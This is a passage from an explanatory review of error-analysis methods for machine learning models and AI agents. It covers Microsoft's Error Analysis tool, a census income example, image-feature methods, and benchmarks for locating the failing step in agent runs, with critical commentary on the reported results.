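The same problem arises in multi-agent systems, in which several language-model agents share a task. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *DoVer* that a diagnosis made only from a system's logs is an untested hypothesis. Their method edits the suspected step and reruns the system from there. On two sets of tasks, it turned 18% and 28% of failed attempts into successes.

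A successful rerun can mislead, because these systems' output varies from one run to the next. *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared full reruns with a targeted edit that kept all the earlier steps fixed. Full reruns, with or without feedback on the failed answer, repaired at most 6.9% of 536 failures in up to three attempts, while one targeted edit repaired 20.15%. Anyone applying the 2017 repair procedure to such a system would need a similar control.

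### One system and no test with designers

The 2018 results all come from one captioning system. Singla and colleagues later used decision trees and mutual information to analyse image classifiers trained on ImageNet, so this part of the approach carries over to another task. But they analysed single models with automatically extracted features, and so did not test the component views or the crowd corrections.

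Nushi and colleagues did not test whether the reports help designers. They found the cat, kite and standing examples themselves, and they already knew the captioning system well from the repair study. Singla and colleagues got favourable feedback from 14 practitioners, but it was on their own later method, and they did not describe a comparison group. A direct test would give two groups of designers the same system, give only one group Pandora's reports, and compare how much each group's chosen repairs improved the system.

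## Microsoft's Error Analysis tool and what it left out

According to Microsoft (2021), Error Analysis began as a research project in 2018, the year of the Pandora study. Microsoft Research ran the project with Aether, the company's advisory committee on AI ethics. In 2019 the team worked with Microsoft's Mixed Reality group to add the tool to the company's internal AI infrastructure, and in February 2021 Microsoft released it as open-source software. The launch post, *Responsible Machine Learning with Error Analysis* (Nushi, 2021), lists the Pandora study first among the related research.

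Customers then asked for a single interface to Microsoft's various tools for checking models, according to *Responsible AI*, Microsoft's article about how the tools came about. Microsoft responded with the Responsible AI dashboard, which Sameki and Nushi (2021) introduced that December in *Responsible AI dashboard*. The dashboard opens with Error Analysis and adds tools for exploring data, explaining predictions and estimating causal effects.

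In the same article, Nushi explains why many research ideas never become tools. Some are "so fancy that they cannot be used in the real world", and even usable ones need a lot of work on how data scientists would interact with them.

The tool is still available. Microsoft's *Assess errors in machine learning models*, part of the documentation for its Azure cloud service, still described it as a component of the dashboard in June 2026. depscope's *raiwidgets* listed about 1,700 weekly downloads of the package in May 2026. Development seems to have slowed. In January 2025, RepositoryStats' *microsoft / responsible-ai-toolbox* listed the latest release as July 2024.

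### Finding a cohort and diagnosing it

A developer gives Error Analysis a trained model, a table of data and the correct answers. The tool marks each prediction as right or wrong. The developer then looks for cohorts (subgroups defined by feature values) where the model errs more often than overall.

There are two ways to look. For the heatmap, the developer picks one or two features, such as education and sex, and sees the error rate for each combination of values. This works best for someone who already suspects a problem. The error tree needs no prior suspicion, because the algorithm chooses the questions, as in Pandora. It can also combine more than two features. Each node of the tree comes with three figures:

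- Error rate is the share of cases in the node that the model gets wrong.
- Error coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the node.
- Data representation is the number of cases in the node.

A developer who looked only at error rates would favour tiny groups. Looking only at coverage, the share of all errors that a group contains, would favour large ones, since the top node always covers 100%. Suppose a model makes 2,365 errors on 10,000 people, and one node has an error rate of 96.77%. That node could contain 30 errors among 31 people, which is 1.3% of all the errors, or 300 errors among 310 people, which is 12.7%. Fixing the larger group would remove ten times as many errors. A small group's error rate is also less trustworthy, because it can be extreme by chance.

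The developer can save a cohort and draw a new tree or heatmap inside it. In the next stage, diagnosis, comparing the cohort's data with the rest may show that the cohort is under-represented, and reading individual records may turn up wrong labels or missing features. Model explanations show which features most influence the predictions for the cohort. The developer can also edit one record and watch the prediction change. In Nushi's example, the model wrongly predicts that a 32-year-old earns less than $50,000, and changing the person's age to 42 corrects the prediction.

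### The census example

Nushi demonstrates the tool on the UCI Census Income dataset, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. The model is wrong for 23.65% of people. The heatmap shows error rates of up to 83% for people with higher education, and higher rates for men than for women. In one node of the tree, which contains married people with more than 12 years of education and a capital gain above 4,401, the error rate is 96.77%.

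The tree may mostly describe who earns more, although these cohorts look like serious blind spots. Only about 24% of the people in this dataset earn more than $50,000, so a model that answered "under" for everyone would also be wrong about 24% of the time. Its error rate in any cohort would be the share of high earners there. That share is higher for men and for people with more education, and it is probably very high for married, educated people with large capital gains.

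The model probably predicts "under" for most people, though not for everyone, as the example of the 42-year-old shows. This is because it consists of only three boosted decision trees. Such a model starts from the average outcome, and each tree normally moves the predictions by a small step. Nushi points out that high earners are the majority among the most educated people but not in the data overall. She doesn't compare the model with one that always predicts "under".

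The 96.77% is still a real failure, since a model that misses nearly all the high earners in a group is not much use for that group, but the likely repair is different. More data on married graduates would probably do little for a model that hardly ever predicts "over", while more trees or a lower threshold might fix many cohorts at once. A developer could check this by counting how many of the errors are missed high earners.

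Sameki and Nushi make a similar check in their own example, a model that predicts whether a house will sell for more than the median price. The model is wrong for 11.92% of houses overall, 24.35% of large old houses and 6.35% of large new ones. Among houses that sold above the median, it missed 37.2% of the older ones and 2.9% of the newer ones. Most of the newer houses sold above the median, so the model could do well on them by always answering "more". Sameki and Nushi suggest collecting more data on expensive old houses.

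### What the tool kept and what it dropped

Error Analysis kept Pandora's decision tree, which separates failures from successes, and other researchers have kept working on the same idea. Eberlein, Cito and Grunske tested a tool called MMDFAST on 11 datasets in *Efficient Understanding of Machine Learning Model Mispredictions* (2025). MMDFAST first trains a separate model to predict the original model's errors and keeps only the most informative features, three by default. It then builds short rules from shallow decision trees.

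One of the datasets has about 50,000 code commits, and the model predicts which will cause merge conflicts. An earlier rule-learning method took 37 minutes to produce rules with a precision of 0.186 (the share of flagged commits that the model got wrong) and a recall of 0.443 (the share of the model's errors that were flagged). MMDFAST took under two seconds, and its rules had a precision of 0.344 and a recall of 0.617. Good models for this task are about 95% accurate, so MMDFAST's rules would flag roughly 9% of commits and catch 62% of the errors.

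One condition in the rule is that the commit involves files changed in parallel. Conflicts are unlikely without such changes, so the rule may partly describe where conflicts happen, just as the census tree may describe who earns more.

Error Analysis leaves out Pandora's crowd judgments. It counts a prediction as wrong when it differs from the label in the dataset, so a developer with a captioning system would have to collect human verdicts before using the tool. It also doesn't have people describe the inputs, so the tree can split only on columns that already exist. If a model fails on photographs taken at night and no column records the time of day, the tree can't split on that condition.

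The tool also omits the component views, because it analyses one model as a unit. For the captioning system, it could have shown that kitchen scenes fail often, but not whether the Visual Detector or the Caption Reranker caused the failures. This omission doesn't matter for a single model, but it is the most serious one for anyone with a component-based system, since even the captioning system's designers had guessed wrong about which component to improve.

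The third omission is automatic grouping by topic. Developers can draw a separate tree for each cohort, but they have to define the cohorts themselves, so they may miss the accuracy Pandora gained from separate trees. The loss is probably smaller for tabular data, where the tree's first splits can already separate meaningful groups, such as married and unmarried people.

Nushi's remark about fancy ideas suggests why Microsoft left these parts out. Pandora needs new crowd tasks for every system. A table with labels has the same form whether it describes houses or taxpayers, so one tool that works on such tables can serve many teams.

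### Readable features for images

A decision tree needs features to split on, and photographs don't come with them, so people or a model must supply them. Singla and colleagues, who cite Pandora, developed a method called Barlow that takes the features from a second neural network, trained to keep its answers when someone slightly alters an image. Earlier research had found that people can more easily recognise the internal features of such networks. Singla and colleagues argue against relying on crowd workers for the features, because the labels cost money and people may attend to different things in an image than a model does.

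Barlow groups images by their correct class or by the class the model predicted. For each group, it keeps the 20 features with the highest mutual information with failure and trains a tree at most three levels deep. A person still has to work out what each feature means. To help, Barlow shows the images that activate the feature most, heatmaps of the relevant regions, and versions of the images altered to strengthen the feature.

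The model under study had an error rate of 30.9% on images of purses. Among the images where a feature that seems to represent a buckle was weak, the rate was 41.8%, and these images accounted for 64% of the errors. The figures imply that these images made up about 47% of all the purse images, so the errors were only moderately concentrated in them. One possible repair is to train the model on more images of purses without visible buckles, or with the buckles masked.

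Cabrera and colleagues kept people in the process and gave them more freedom. In their system, Deblinder, users write a sentence about why they think a model failed, and developers search the collected sentences for patterns. Users can report failures that no test set contains and no existing feature describes, but developers have to do more of the analysis by hand than they do with Pandora.

### Which step of an agent's work went wrong?

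Pandora's question about components arises again with AI agents, which use language models to carry out tasks over many steps. *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), a project led from Microsoft Research, collected 170 failed runs and marked the critical step in each, the first error from which the agent did not recover. The paper does not cite Pandora, although Kamar co-authored the paper on Magentic-One, one of the agent systems whose failures *AGENTRX* studies.

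AgentRx first converts the logs of different systems to a common format. A language model then writes checks based on the descriptions of the agent's tools, any rules for the task, and the run itself. In one run, a shopping assistant reported 11 available T-shirt options, and AgentRx generated a check that recounts the options in the shop's data and compares the count with the assistant's. AgentRx records each failed check with the evidence. Finally, in another call, a language model reads the run and the record, picks the critical step and assigns one of nine causes, such as misreading a tool's output.

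The table shows how often the step chosen using GPT-5 exactly matched the human annotation. The AgentRx column gives results for its best configuration in each group.

| Source of the failed runs | Runs | GPT-5 reading the run alone | AgentRx |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ-bench (retail tasks) | 39 | 29.9% | 42.7% |
| Flash (cloud incidents) | 42 | 80.2% | 82.5% |
| Magentic-One (web and file tasks) | 44 | 32.6% | 36.4% |
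| Two earlier collections of failures | 45 | 51.9% | 61.5% |

Barke and colleagues report an average improvement of 75% over prior work, but that is relative to an older method that did worse than GPT-5 alone on the retail tasks, with 18.8%. Against GPT-5 alone, the gains range from about 2 to 13 percentage points, and choosing the best configuration after seeing the results makes them look somewhat larger. Flash runs are easy partly because half of them have three steps or fewer. (An earlier version, which Microsoft Research's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* (2026) announced in March, used 115 runs and has different headline figures.)

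The method can also misidentify a later symptom as the cause. In one run, an agent planned as if it had downloaded a PDF when it had not, but AgentRx identified a safety block much later in the run as the cause. But the version that writes all its checks at once costs only $0.18 per run, while human annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes for each.

*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (Yeh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) dropped the assumption that a single step causes a failure, because failures often come from several errors that compound. The 2017 repair study had made much the same point about the captioning system. The 2026 paper's method, OAT, learns what normal progress looks like from fewer than 100 successful runs and flags the steps of a failed run that depart from it most.

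They tested OAT on Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs with one decisive step marked in each. OAT's top three steps included the decisive one in 45.1% of runs, and GPT-5's answer included it in 27.5%. But naming three steps per run makes it more likely that one of them is right. Only 15.0% of the steps OAT named were right, against 13.7% for one step picked at random. OAT's ranking of all the steps is more impressive, since it placed the decisive step above another step about 76% of the time, where chance would give 50%.

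Results also depend heavily on where the failures come from. In *RecordRoute*, Duan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to recognise decisive steps from their wording. It found the exact step in 90.86% of runs where researchers had planted the error, but in only 27.06% of naturally occurring failures in another collection. The natural runs were also longer, averaging about 27 steps compared with about six, and there were far fewer natural failures to learn from. Still, a developer should expect something closer to the lower figure on long runs. Newer language models may do better, since the strongest one in the AgentRx and OAT tests was GPT-5.

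### Do the reports help people?

The best practical evidence comes from Facebook, where engineers used the rule-learning method that MMDFAST builds on. Eberlein and colleagues report that the rules identified long iOS crash reports as a major source of errors in a model called Bug2Commit. The engineers added features to handle these reports, and errors fell. There was no comparison group, but the case does follow the method's findings through to a repair.

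Nushi's launch post for Error Analysis includes no test of the tool with users. Microsoft's release announcement quotes the head of AI at Scandinavian Airlines, who thought the tool could "potentially help" but gave no results.

The image methods have been tested in small user studies. All 14 practitioners who tried Barlow could describe the feature behind at least one of the two groups of images they inspected, and ten could describe both. The others struggled when a feature mixed two things, such as sky and wires, or when its visual meaning was unclear. In the Deblinder study, ten practitioners found consistent failures in a model that detects eyeglasses, and Cabrera and colleagues improved the model by retraining it on more data from the groups where it failed. That is stronger evidence than favourable comments, but it doesn't show that the practitioners would have done worse with another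 tool.

*Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) is less encouraging. It tested how people interpret the output of slice discovery algorithms, which search for groups of images on which a model does badly. People who saw the same group formed different ideas about what was wrong. Even when a description fitted most images in a group, the model did not necessarily do badly on images fitting that description in general. Someone might see a group of failures that are mostly purses without buckles, while the model handles most such purses well. Developers can check for this by collecting new images that fit the description and measuring the error rate on them before changing the model.

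Error Analysis avoids part of this problem because it defines a cohort by explicit feature values and computes the error rate for everyone in it. Two developers looking at the married graduates in the census data would agree on who they are and how often the model is wrong about them, but could still disagree about why, and so about what to fix.
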